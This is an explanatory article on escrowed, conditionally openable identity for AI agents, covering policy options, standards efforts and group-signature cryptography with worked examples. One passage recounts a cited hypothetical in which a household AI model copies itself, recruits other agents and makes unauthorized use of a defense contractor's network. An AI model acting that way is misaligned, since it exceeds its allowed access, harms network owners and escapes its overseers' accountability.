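# Escrowed and Conditional De-anonymization of AI Agents

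## What escrowed identity for AI agents means

Escrowed identity lets someone use a service without giving a name, while a designated party can later open a sealed record of the name. *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) introduced the idea with three parties. A does not tell B who A is, but gives B information from which an authorized third party, E, could work out A's identity. B also gets a guarantee that E will succeed if the need arises.

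AI agents are a new use for this old idea. An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making payments or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. When an agent does damage, people need to find whoever is behind it. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "identity binding" for checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, and they stress that the link can be visible only to authorized parties. Industry has mostly rejected anonymity instead. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, report that leading vendors of identity software treat "no anonymous agents"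 as a baseline requirement. They have a stake in the matter because they built an alternative, China's national identity system for agents, but the vendor slogans they quote support their claim.

### A fraud without a name

Suppose a shop sells prepaid software licenses and delivers the codes as soon as an order arrives, with payment due in fourteen days. It accepts orders from agents that show a credential. One night an agent orders $8,000 worth of licenses. Someone resells the codes before morning, and the payment never comes. The shop's records contain a signed order, proof that the buyer's agent had a valid credential, and a block of scrambled data that the shop cannot read, but no name. When the shop goes to court, the court asks who the defendant is.

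The *principal* is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acted, say a small trading company. The *operator* runs the agent, and may be the trading company itself or a hosting firm with thousands of such customers. The shop is the *service*, which checked the agent's credential. Months earlier, an *issuer* confirmed from the company's registration papers that it existed, then issued the credential. The scrambled block is the escrowed identity, and the *opener* can unscramble it using a secret *opening key*. A cautious designer splits that key among several *key holders* so that, for example, any two out of three must cooperate before anyone learns anything.

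The court's order is the *trigger*, the event that permits an opening. The shop hands over its record of the disputed order. Two key holders check the court's papers and apply their shares of the key, which reveals either the trading company's name or a registration number that the issuer can match to a name. As He and colleagues point out, a court needs two links, one from the action to the agent and another from the agent to the principal. The signed order in the shop's record links the action to the agent, and the opening links the agent to the company. Whether the company is liable is still undecided, since a thief may have hijacked its agent or used its credentials.

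### The tools

A *digital signature* is a number that someone computes from a message and a secret key, and that anybody can check with a matching public key. Chaum (1985), in *Security without Identification*, explained it with a codebook in two halves. The owner keeps the front half, which turns words into code words, and gives out the back half, which turns them back again. If a coded text comes out of the back half as sensible English, the owner of the front half must have written it. Nobody without the secret key can produce a signature that passes the check, so outsiders cannot forge a message and the signer cannot later disown one. The check shows only that the key was used, so somebody still has to establish which person holds it. Anyone who signs everywhere with the same key also leaves a trail that is easy to follow. Chator, Green and Tiwari describe this trail as an identifiable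 digital fingerprint in *SoK*, their 2025 survey of signatures that protect privacy.

*Public-key encryption* uses a pair of keys in the opposite direction. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's secret key unlocks it. This guarantees that everyone else, including whoever stores or carries the locked message, learns nothing about its contents. In escrowed identity, the recipient is the opener, who may have nothing to do for years. The locking step mixes in fresh random numbers, so locking the same name twice gives two blocks of data that look unrelated. Without the random numbers, the same name would always give the same block, and services could use it to track a customer without opening it.

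A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, including the secret used to prove it. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. An agent could prove that its credential comes from a certain issuer and has not expired, without revealing the credential itself. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, these proofs let an agent present only the attributes that a service needs and prevent services from linking its separate visits.

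An *anonymous credential* combines a signature with such a proof. The issuer signs a statement about the holder. The holder then proves in zero knowledge that it has the issuer's signature on a statement meeting the service's conditions, without showing the signature. The service can rely on the facts because only the issuer could have signed them, but it can't tell one valid holder from another. In the basic form, nobody can undo this anonymity, which is the shop's problem.

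Encryption lets a designated opener recover the person's identity later. In the fuller 1998 version of *Identity Escrow*, Kilian and Petrank sketch the most direct way to do this. The issuer signs a message stating that a certain person belongs to the group. To get in, the person encrypts the message and its signature with the opener's public key, hands over the result, and proves in zero knowledge that decrypting it would yield a valid signed authorization. Without that proof, a cheat could encrypt a blank message, and nobody would find out until a court ordered it opened. Kilian and Petrank thought this general version completely impractical and spent the rest of the paper on faster special-purpose versions that follow the same logic.

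### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

| Arrangement | What the other side sees | What an opener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Proof of some facts, with no lasting label | Nothing, because there is no opener |
| Pseudonymity | A lasting label, such as an account name or a public key | Nothing, unless somebody keeps a list matching labels to names; then the name, and with it everything done under that label |
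| Escrowed identity | Proof of some facts, plus a sealed name | The name behind one use of the credential; in some designs, the principal's other uses too |
| Escrow of encryption keys | Messages that outsiders cannot read | The key, and so the content of the messages |

The table covers only the anonymity of the credential. A network address or a payment may still identify the principal, and He and colleagues leave that kind of traffic analysis outside the scope of their design. Cryptographers have deliberately designed some signatures without an opener. In a *ring signature*, as Chator and colleagues describe it, the signer assembles a group without any central setup, and the group has no manager who could identify which member signed.

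A pseudonym would help the shop a little, because the shop could block the account and warn other shops about it, though it still could not sue. Real systems also mix the categories. He and colleagues say their design differs from pseudonymity because an agent's public address reveals nothing about its principal. But they concede that within any one service, the same agent identifier links that agent's credentialed calls over time. The agent in that system is in effect pseudonymous, and its principal's identity is in escrow.

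Identity escrow is most often confused with the escrow of encryption keys, because the two share a word and a history. *Failsafe Key Escrow* (Kilian and Leighton, 1994) describes a version of key escrow in which users choose their own keys but must share the secret ones with a group of trustees, who can rebuild any user's secret key when a court orders it. The US government's Clipper chip of the 1990s also used key escrow. In these systems the court wants to know what people said, whereas in the license fraud the shop already has the whole conversation and lacks only the other party's name.

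Kilian and Petrank thought this difference made identity escrow much easier to accept. Two people exchanging secret messages both lose by following a key escrow rule, and they can usually get around it. A service that controls access, by contrast, wants the sealed name and can turn away anyone who does not supply it. Many such services would otherwise demand a full name, so escrow may also give the customer more privacy. Kilian and Petrank add that an opener cannot uncover identities on its own, since the service has to ask for the identity first. That check is limited, because an authority able to compel the opener can often compel the service too. An opening key is also worth stealing, just as a trustee's share is, and He and colleagues accept that the security community's long-standing objections to all kinds of escrow apply to their design.

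### Where the idea came from

Chaum was writing against what he called a "dossier society." Organizations were using universal identification numbers to match their records on people, and the obvious response to fraud was to identify people more thoroughly, through linked databases, national identity cards, and perhaps fingerprints. Chaum argued that security didn't require giving up so much privacy. In his scheme, each person would use a different pseudonym with every organization and carry the keys in a personal card computer. People could use a credential earned under one pseudonym with another, and nobody could connect the two, even if every organization conspired. A special "is-a-person" body, which might check thumbprints, would give each person a single signature, so that nobody could hold two pseudonyms with the same organization.

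Chaum's plan had no opener and dealt with abuse by exclusion. Organizations would periodically issue a credential certifying no serious abuse, and other organizations would refuse to do business with anyone who lacked it. The license thief might be refused by every shop by the following month, but the shop would still have lost $8,000 and have nobody to sue. Chaum accepted this limit, reasoning that a serious offender can always go underground and that a transaction system can then only prevent further transactions.

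Group signatures, which Chaum and Eugène van Heyst proposed in 1991, introduced the power to recover an anonymous signer's name. As Camenisch summarizes in *Efficient and Generalized Group Signatures*, any member can sign anonymously on behalf of the group, and a designated group manager can identify the signer in a later dispute. In the basic scheme, the manager also decides who joins, and the two powers together are a lot to entrust to one body.

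Kilian and Petrank separated those jobs. Their running example is a parking garage with automated entry. The garage normally needs to know only that its customers have paid, but if someone commits a murder there, a driver may need to be identified. An issuer hands out the passes, and a separate escrow agent can identify a driver afterward. Kilian and Petrank wanted the escrow agent to be inactive until needed, so that its key could be kept in a bank vault. They also wanted a guarantee that neither it nor the issuer could impersonate a customer. The more general form of that guarantee is now called non-frameability, which means that no one, including the issuer and the opener, can make an innocent member appear to have signed.

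In the version of Kilian and Petrank's scheme built on group signatures, the escrow agent recovers only a number and must ask the issuer whose it is. If the issuer has closed down or refuses to help, the escrow agent cannot identify the customer. Kilian and Petrank noted that this is an advantage for some purposes, since a customer cannot be identified without a second body's help. They were also frank about the standard of proof, writing that every security claim in the paper comes with an implicit "Well, it sure looks to us that..." in front of it.

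### What changes when the customer is an agent

An escrowed identity record for an AI agent has to identify the principal, the person or company behind the agent, whose passport or company registration is much harder to multiply than the agent itself. A credential that identifies only the agent is of little use to a court, because the agent may be gone by the time of the hearing and its owner can start another in seconds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a household assistant tries to speed up the internet connection, makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in cheaper agents from elsewhere. Three months later, the FBI arrives to investigate unauthorized use of a defense contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The paper describes starting a new instance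 of a model as "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity. That phrase is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that starting an instance is easier.

One principal can still run many agents. The Chinese system checks a person's identity once and then records a link for each new agent. Sub-agents that work through the same connector share their parent's key, so opening the escrowed identity reveals the principal but not which sub-agent acted, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge. This matters less to the shop than to an engineer trying to find out what went wrong.

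Agents also use many services in a day. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that today's login standards work well within a single organization's systems but may fall short when agents move between organizations. Such an agent leaves a far more detailed trail than a driver does, so unlinkable credentials protect more of its user's privacy but also conceal more wrongdoing. For example, a thief who takes $80 from each of a hundred shops has stolen as much as the thief in the license case, but each shop's small loss hardly justifies a court order.

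All those services would also have to accept credentials from the same issuers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists. The closest precedent it finds is Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority that made encrypted web connections nearly universal, but no single party has the standing or funding to build the equivalent for agents. Canceling a credential is also awkward. Decentralized systems handle this by letting credentials expire quickly, which works better for short tasks than for agents that run for months.

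Someone must also decide whose name to seal. Chan and colleagues note that the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them could all bear some responsibility. South adds that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves a whole team. Opening the escrow can reveal only the name recorded at enrollment. In the license fraud, that name is the trading company's, but the instruction to buy may have come from one of its employees or from an outsider who had taken over the agent. Arbel and colleagues treat finding the human in charge as a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold that person liable. He and colleagues warn that the name may belong to a *straw principal*, a real person recruited or coerced to stand in for the party actually responsible.

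## Deciding whether, and for which actions, an agent should be traceable

The shop in the license fraud could take its case to court only because someone had decided, months earlier, that an agent buying on credit must carry an escrowed identity. A designer has to decide whether an agent should be traceable, and for which actions, before choosing any cryptography, and escrow is one of at least five options.

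### The rival answers

Under open naming, every agent shows its principal's name to everyone it deals with. The shop would have known by morning whom to sue, and it could have checked the company's payment record before shipping anything. According to He and colleagues, identity firms such as Vouched and Trulioo are building public "Know Your Agent" profiles that work this way. Chan and colleagues make the commercial case by analogy with ridesharing, where identity checks on drivers reassure passengers who would otherwise stay away. People might likewise deal more readily with strangers' agents if the agents' principals were identified.

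Making agents traceable reduces honest users' privacy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a traveler whose agent must find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If every request carried her name, the companies handling the requests could piece all of that together. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to doxxing (the publication of private details to invite harassment), deter whistleblowers and discourage people from voicing novel ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. Even a system that shows names only to authorized parties has to collect them, and a security flaw can leak them.

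A platform could instead keep the name to itself and produce it under subpoena. Chan and colleagues compare such an intermediary to an internet service provider, which can give customer records to criminal investigators. This takes no new cryptography, and courts already know how to subpoena a company. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* objects that the platform ends up with a history of everything its customers' agents do. The essay is based on an August 2026 talk by the founder of a company that builds identity systems for governments. The arrangement also works only while the agent stays on one platform. If an agent reasons with one company's model, browses through a second company's service and pays through a third, each company sees only part of its activity. The trail may then end at an API key, a password-like code for software, which someone could have stolen.

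SpruceID proposes "identity trusts" as a remedy. A regulated bank, fiduciary or independent organization would issue the agent's credential, keep the link to the person behind it, and disclose the name only under defined conditions, much as banks now answer lawful requests for customer records. The shop would not see the name, and neither would a government without legal process. SpruceID does not specify the conditions or who should qualify as an issuer. A trust can also read its own files, so a bribed employee or a thief who copies the database gets every name in it.

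The European Union's digital identity wallet lets people hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal each time, such as their age but not their name. SpruceID estimates that more than 840 million people worldwide are eligible for wallet credentials, up from about 65 million in 2021, so an agent could use credentials its owner may already have. He and colleagues object that a user can choose to disclose nothing, that nobody can approve thousands of an agent's disclosures one by one, and that a court has no other way to get the information if the user disappears. The license thief would have refused to disclose a name. A shop can deny credit to anyone who refuses, but then it also learns the name of every honest customer who buys on credit.

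The case for escrowed identity is strongest here. The shop has a way to identify a defendant without learning who its honest customers are, and no company involved holds a list of names that could be stolen, sold or subpoenaed. But everyone has to trust whoever can open the record. Services also lose some of their usual defenses. He and colleagues concede that under their design a platform cannot ban a principal, because the principal can return with a new agent, and that a bad reputation does not follow the principal to that new agent.

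A service can also limit harm without any tracing. The license fraud worked because the shop gave fourteen days' credit to a stranger. If the shop had asked for payment on delivery, it would have lost nothing and would not have needed to know anyone's name. Permissions can also limit harm without identification because, as Flanagan points out, a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without knowing who gave it. For example, a bank could issue the agent a payment credential that works only up to a certain amount and with a certain merchant. Exclusion is the weakest of these tools, because blocking one account achieves little when the next one is free, unless something like Chaum's "is-a-person" body prevents people from opening more. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from multiple fake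 accounts.

### Does a victim need the principal's name?

He et al. argue that only tracing gives a harmed party a legal remedy. In their view, monitoring an anonymous agent, however closely, doesn't identify a defendant. A ruined reputation may warn other customers but doesn't compensate the person already harmed. Preventive controls sometimes fail, and courts then have to deal with the resulting harm. That leaves attribution, which they define as a reliable path from an action to a specific legal person, open only through due process. They limit the argument to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract, and they want the other methods to continue alongside attribution.

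The points about watching and reputation seem right. The problem is the argument's last step, which goes from the victim needing somebody who will pay to the victim needing the principal in particular.

A deposit can protect a shop without identifying anyone. The trading company's agent places $8,000 with a neutral holder before ordering, and the shop claims it if the bill goes unpaid. This works for one shop, but separate deposits with a hundred shops would tie up $800,000, which a small company doesn't have. A shared deposit would tie up less, but a thief who robs several shops in one night could exhaust it. Somebody also has to judge whether the shop's claim is honest. And a deposit protects only those who asked for one, so it wouldn't help a hospital whose network the agent breaks into, because the hospital never made a deal with the agent.

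Insurance goes further. The shop could insure itself against unpaid invoices and collect without learning the thief's name. Chan and colleagues mention insurers among the parties that might take responsibility for some of an agent's actions, and suggest that records of how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers design their policies. But an insurer that keeps paying for anonymous fraud has to pass the cost on to honest customers, and it would probably soon want a name to pursue or a sealed record it could ask a court to open.

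The law could also hold operators liable. A hosting firm with thousands of customers has an address and assets, so the shop could sue the firm, which could then recover the money from its customer. The firm would have a strong reason to identify its customers beforehand, so a platform would again hold their names. Operator liability adds nothing when the principal runs the agent on its own computer, as He and colleagues assume in their design, because the operator is then the unknown principal.

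To be compensated, a victim needs a known party who can pay, such as an insurer, and that party need not be the agent's principal. Tracing is hardest to replace when the loss is very large, when it falls on a stranger, or when the purpose is to punish or stop the wrongdoer, which an insurer's payment doesn't do.

The remedy escrow offers is also limited. In the design He and colleagues describe, victims cannot find out for themselves who harmed them and must persuade an authority to trace the agent, so the shops that lost $80 each have little hope of redress. He and colleagues defend this limit as necessary to keep names from snooping businesses, and say that readers who find that answer insufficient should reject the model.

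Supporters of traceability also argue that full anonymity was never available. No major jurisdiction permits untraceable financial or contractual activity at scale, except in cash, so they see the only question as how to constrain the tracing. This is persuasive for banking, since the law already requires banks to identify their customers. It is much less persuasive for searching, reading and comparing prices, which people do every day without showing identification.

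### How many actions to record

A name is useful to a court only if a record connects the agent to the disputed act. The "accountability surface," a term used by He and colleagues, is the set of actions that leave a verified, retained record tied to the agent's identity. The designer can make this set larger or smaller by choosing how often the agent proves its status. The agent might do so once per session, when it connects to a service, or once per call, each time it makes a request such as asking for a price or placing an order. At the finest level, it also signs each message within the session.

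Suppose the trading company's agent makes 1,000 calls a day. It connects once to each of 20 shops, makes 50 calls per session and sends four messages per call. Suppose also that the agent shows the same public identifier everywhere, as in the system He and colleagues describe.

| Level | Records per day | What a court can prove | What services can link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what ordinary evidence supports, such as payment and network logs | Nothing through the credential |
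| Session | 20 | This agent connected to this shop on this day | One shop: the agent's daily visits. All 20 together: the list of shops it uses |
| Call | 1,000 | This agent made the call that placed the order | One shop: 1,500 calls in 30 days. All 20 together: 30,000 calls |
| Message | 4,000 signed messages, plus the call records | The agent's key signed these exact words | The same calls, with contents that a shop can show to outsiders as genuine |

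The differences matter once the company contests the bill. If the company denies ordering anything, a shop with only a session record has to rely on its own logs to show what happened after the agent connected. With a call record, the shop can refute the denial. If the company admits the order but says it was for $800, the call record may not help, and the shop needs the signed message with the amount in it.

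Finer records also make it quicker to cut off a rogue agent. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day makes one every 86 seconds on average, so if services checked its credential at every call, a canceled credential would fail within a minute or two. If they checked only once per session, the agent could keep making calls until it disconnected.

A single shop can already link the 50 calls in one session, but more privacy is lost when shops keep their records and combine them. He et al. acknowledge that services acting together can build a profile of an agent this way, and that the profile may reveal the principal even without a name. For example, an agent that trades one firm's inventory is easy to recognize as that firm's.

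They present this as a trade-off in which better evidence means more linking, but the trade-off results largely from the fixed identifier. With unlinkable credentials, the shops would have nothing to match, and an opener could still recover the name behind a disputed order. An investigator who wanted the agent's whole history might then have to request many openings, which would inconvenience the police but protect everyone else.

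Most of the agent's calls probably need no record. Chan and colleagues doubt that linking mouse clicks to agents is feasible and ask whether to link groups of actions instead. SpruceID expects the strongest demand for identity where an agent crosses organizational boundaries, exercises meaningful authority, or does something with financial, legal or regulatory consequences. It sees no such need when an agent researches a topic or visits a public website. If the agent makes 1,000 calls in a day, of which 970 are price checks and 30 are orders, a rule that covers only orders cuts the records to 30 and still preserves the evidence the shops need. But an attacker could do damage through calls that look harmless, such as by probing a shop's website for weaknesses, and those calls would leave no record.

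### What standards groups are working on

Standards work in late 2026 deals mostly with linking actions to agents, and much less with who may learn the principal's name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a group called Web Bot Auth that is developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites (Flanagan, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, 2026). Another IETF group maintains OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing a password. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026), Flanagan reports that this group spent its autumn meetings on whether old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. The proposals it discussed are not yet standards.

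The work closest to escrow is on auditing. In July, the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but an exploratory session under that name took place in San Francisco in November. Its agenda included half an hour to debate the scope and charter of a possible group.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket she cannot cancel. Her agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent, and she cannot tell which agent made the mistake. The draft proposes that users, agents and services each keep records of instructions, actions, delegations and changes in permission. A shared tracking number would connect the records, and each record could state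 whom the agent was acting for.

That tracking number would also let services track a user from one service to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The encrypted version resembles escrow, but decrypting it reveals a label rather than a legal name, so somebody would still have to know whose label it is. They also concede that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. The draft is a personal proposal without formal standing at the IETF.

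Broader agreement looks some way off. At a July session in Vienna on protocols for agents, participants voted 154 to 51 to form a working group and then rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to the news site Forkast. The draft IETF minutes, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), describe such shows of hands as non-binding. In April, Vouched proposed a common framework for agent identity and delegation to a credentials group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The W3C minutes, *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), report that the group was then enforcing a ban on non-human agents on its mailing list so that every message would come from an identifiable individual.

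### A test for choosing

He et al. take their test from the law of proportionality. Judges who apply it ask whether a measure has a proper purpose, whether it works, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. For agents, the main question is whether the principal has more to fear from private firms or from the state. He et al. favor escrow if private firms are the greater threat, because it keeps the principal's name from platforms and trading partners. If the state is the greater threat, they favor user control, because escrow concentrates the power that the principal fears. The gravity of the agent's actions and the quality of the courts can change the answer. He et al. say not to deploy escrow where judges cannot credibly restrain whoever does the tracing.

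The trading company fits the case for escrow fairly well. Its competitors would want to know who its suppliers are, and an $8,000 contract has legal consequences. For a journalist whose agent collects documents about a government ministry, the state is the greater threat, so the test favors letting the journalist decide whether to disclose their identity.

One person can be in both positions on the same day, though, and a national scheme has to apply one arrangement to millions of people. He and colleagues accept that the test cannot settle a balanced case, and they decline to say whether their own system in China passes it.

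A bigger weakness is that the test compares only user control, state-run escrow, and a cryptographic scheme in which several key holders must cooperate. It leaves out prepayment, deposits and identity trusts, even though proportionality is supposed to favor the least intrusive measure that works. Payment on delivery would have stopped the license fraud without collecting a name. A designer applying the test should therefore first ask why the shop needs to sell on credit to strangers. There may be a good reason, since business customers often expect credit, but the case for escrow depends on having one.

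The condition about courts also applies beyond escrow. A government that no judge can restrain can seize a platform's customer list or an identity trust's files as easily as it can seize escrowed identities, so weak courts are a reason against every arrangement that stores names. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the agent economy will split between the two groups. No mutual recognition agreements for agent identities exist yet, but the pattern of future agreements will show whether the prediction is right.

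### Agents that carry no credential

An opener cannot trace an agent that has no credential. In the system that He and colleagues describe, registration is voluntary, but services that require a credential put pressure on people to register. They write that a person who never links an agent "is not responsible for it," but that can be true only of the registry's records. A court could still find the owner through payments, network logs or a seized computer, as it would have done before the registry existed.

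A shop can protect itself by refusing orders from agents without credentials, but a network's owner gets no chance to refuse an agent that breaks in. The shop also has to be able to tell agents from people. Chan and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs as unreliable and suggest watching for visitors that act faster than a human could, but an agent can slow down. An agent that uses an ordinary browser and passes for human gets the same terms as human customers. To prevent this, the shop would have to demand credentials from humans too.

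## How group signatures hide a signer and let an opener name one

With a group signature, a shop can check an agent's order without learning which company placed it, and an opener can identify the company later. The group is everyone who has enrolled with the same issuer, so the trading company in the license fraud might share it with a million other principals. Each member holds a different secret key, and the cryptography keeps shops from telling which key made a signature. Giving every member the same key would be a simpler way to hide the signer, but then nobody, including the opener, could identify who signed.

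### The six algorithms

*Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) gives a typical list of the algorithms. There are six if all key generation counts as setup.

| Algorithm | Who runs it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The issuer, the opener and each member | Public parameters that fix the level of security | A secret key and a matching public key for each of them |
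| Join | A new member and the issuer, together | The member's personal key and the issuer's secret key | A group signing key for the member, and an entry in the issuer's registration table |
| Sign | The member | The group signing key and a message | A group signature |
| Verify | Anyone | The group's public key, the message and the signature | Valid or invalid |
| Open | The opener | The opening key, the message, the signature and the registration table | A member's identity with a proof, or a failure |
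| Judge | Anyone | The message, the signature, the named member's public key, the group's public key and the opener's proof | Accept or reject |

The personal key is an ordinary signing key that a certification authority has already tied to the company's legal name. The company uses it at enrollment, and its agent then signs orders with the group signing key. Verify and Judge need no secrets, so a shop can check an order without contacting anyone, and a court, the accused company or a reporter can check an opening. Several bodies can share the opening key without changing anything for the agent or the shop.

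### Encrypting an identity and proving that it is genuine

Most group signatures combine signing, encrypting and proving. Chator and colleagues illustrate this with a simple scheme based on ideas from a 1997 paper by Camenisch and Stadler. Each member has a secret number x. A one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, turns x into a second number z. The issuer signs z, and that signature is the member's certificate.

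To sign an order, the agent encrypts the order together with z under the opener's public key. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that it knows an x matching the encrypted z and has the issuer's signature on that z. The shop checks the proof. If a dispute follows, the opener decrypts z and looks it up in the registration table.

### A toy opening

This example uses ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method, with very small numbers to show the arithmetic of an opening. Every calculation is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The starting number, or generator, is 2. Its powers take eleven different values before they repeat, because 2^11 = 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1.

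1. The opener picks 7 as its secret opening key and publishes 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13.
2. The trading company has the identity 9. To sign an order, its agent draws the random number 3 and computes 2^3 = 8. It also computes a mask from the opener's public key, 13^3 = 2,197, which leaves 12.
3. The agent hides the identity by multiplying it by the mask. 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16, so the shop receives the pair (8, 16).
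4. After the fraud, the opener computes 8^7 = 2,097,152, which leaves 12. This is the agent's mask again, because (2^3)^7 and (2^7)^3 are both 2^21.
5. To divide by 12 modulo 23, the opener multiplies by 2, since 12 × 2 = 24, which leaves 1. 16 × 2 = 32, which leaves 9.

If the agent had drawn 2 instead of 3, the shop would have received (4, 3), which also opens to 9. With numbers this small, anyone could find the opening key by trying eleven exponents. Real systems use numbers of fifty digits or more, so trying every exponent would take far too long.

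### The scheme of Boneh, Boyen and Shacham

*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) presented a scheme with signatures short enough for safety messages between cars, where each signature had to stay under 250 bytes. The scheme, usually called BBS, uses elliptic curves with a *pairing*, a function e that multiplies exponents, so that e(a^m, b^n) = e(a, b)^(mn).

The issuer has a secret number γ. It publishes two fixed values, g₁ and g₂, along with w = g₂^γ. A member's signing key is a pair (A, x), where x is random and

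A = g₁^(1/(γ + x))

The issuer needs γ to compute A, but anyone who sees a pair can check it, because the exponents cancel:

e(A, w · g₂^x) = e(g₁, g₂)

The scheme assumes that nobody can produce a new valid pair without γ, even from many old ones. The value A has the same role as the 9 in the toy example.

The opener has two secret numbers, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and publishes u, v and h such that u^ξ₁ = v^ξ₂ = h. To sign, the agent draws random numbers α and β and encrypts A in three parts:

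T₁ = u^α

T₂ = v^β

T₃ = A · h^(α + β)

The opener removes the mask:

A = T₃ / (T₁^ξ₁ · T₂^ξ₂)

This works because T₁^ξ₁ = h^α and T₂^ξ₂ = h^β. The method resembles ElGamal but uses a second random number and adds a third part to the encrypted block. Plain ElGamal can fail where a pairing exists, because a shop with a list of members' A values could use the pairing to test each one against the encrypted block.

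The agent then has to prove that the block contains a genuine A. It proves that it knows α, β, x, δ₁ = xα and δ₂ = xβ satisfying five equations:

T₁ = u^α

T₂ = v^β

T₁^x · u^(−δ₁) = 1

T₂^x · v^(−δ₂) = 1

e(T₃, g₂)^x · e(h, w)^(−α − β) · e(h, g₂)^(−δ₁ − δ₂) = e(g₁, g₂) / e(T₃, w)

The last equation is the check on a member's pair, rewritten to work with the masked A. The other four confirm that the agent used the same α, β and x throughout.

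To prove all this without revealing the five numbers, the agent blinds them. For α it draws a random rα and computes R₁ = u^rα, and it computes R₂ to R₅ similarly for the other equations. It feeds the order M and all these values into a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable number:

c = H(M, T₁, T₂, T₃, R₁, R₂, R₃, R₄, R₅)

It then computes sα = rα + cα, and does the same for the other four secrets. The signature is (T₁, T₂, T₃, c, sα, sβ, sx, sδ₁, sδ₂). The shop recomputes R₁ as u^sα · T₁^(−c), recomputes the other four the same way, and hashes everything again. It rejects the order if the result differs from c. Since the order goes into the hash, nobody can move a signature from an $800 order to an $8,000 one.

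Three of the nine values in a BBS signature take 171 bits each and six take 170, for a total of 1,533 bits, or 192 bytes. An RSA signature, the common standard at the time, took 128 bytes at similar strength. Security levels have risen since 2004, and Chator and colleagues assume 256 bits per value in their comparisons, which would make a BBS signature 288 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA. At that size, an agent that signs 1,000 calls a day would produce less than 300 kilobytes of signatures daily, regardless of the group's size.

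However, shops may store these signatures for years, and each one contains the signer's encrypted identity. A quantum computer powerful enough to break this type of encryption could reveal the signer of every stored signature without the opener's help. Schemes designed to resist quantum computers have large signatures. A signature in a group of a million members would take about 96 kilobytes in one such scheme, according to the formula Chator and colleagues give for it.

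### Security as a set of games

Cryptographers define security by describing a game and requiring that no attacker with realistic computing power can win it more often than luck allows. Until 2003, group signatures had a long list of overlapping and sometimes vague security requirements. That year, Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi defined two games for group signatures in *Foundations of Group Signatures* and showed that they cover the whole list.

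In the anonymity game, the attacker gets every member's signing key and can ask for signatures to be opened. It picks two members and a message, and a referee flips a coin to decide which of the two signs. The attacker can still ask for any other signature to be opened before guessing who signed. A random guess is right half the time, so the scheme fails only if some attacker does noticeably better.

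Even an attacker with every member's complete key can't pick out one member's orders. So if a court publishes the trading company's A after the fraud case, shops still can't use it to find the company's other orders.

BBS meets a weaker version of the definition, in which the attacker cannot request openings. Boneh and colleagues consider this reasonable because access to the opener will probably be tightly controlled. Delerablée and Pointcheval (2006), in *Dynamic Fully Anonymous Short Group Signatures*, object that openings are bound to happen and that the formal guarantee no longer holds after the first one.

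In the toy example, anyone can multiply the pair (8, 16) by (2, 13) to get (16, 1), which looks new but still opens to 9. A rival could submit the disguised pair in an invented dispute and learn who placed the original order. This simple trick fails in BBS because the opener checks the signature before decrypting, and the disguised block would need a new proof. However, the BBS security proof does not rule out more sophisticated attacks. Delerablée and Pointcheval rule them out by having the agent encrypt A twice under independent keys and prove that both blocks contain the same value. They use curves on which they can assume ElGamal is safe. With some reductions elsewhere, their signatures are 1,444 bits long, slightly shorter than those in the original BBS.

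In the traceability game, the attacker gets the opening key, along with the signing keys of any members it chooses. It wins by producing a valid signature that opens to nobody, or to a member whose key it does not have. If a scheme is secure in this game, thieves who pool their keys can't sign an order that nobody can trace to one of them.

This 2003 model is *static*. The membership is fixed at the start, and one trusted party generates everyone's keys. The model would therefore suit a board of directors better than an issuer that enrolls new agents every day. That party also knows every member's key. The basic version of BBS has the same problem, because the issuer computes each pair (A, x) and could sign orders as any of its customers.

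Bellare, Shi and Zhang (2004), in a sequel also called *Foundations of Group Signatures*, let members join at any time and split the manager into an issuer and an opener. Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, in *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, restate the three games of this *dynamic* model:

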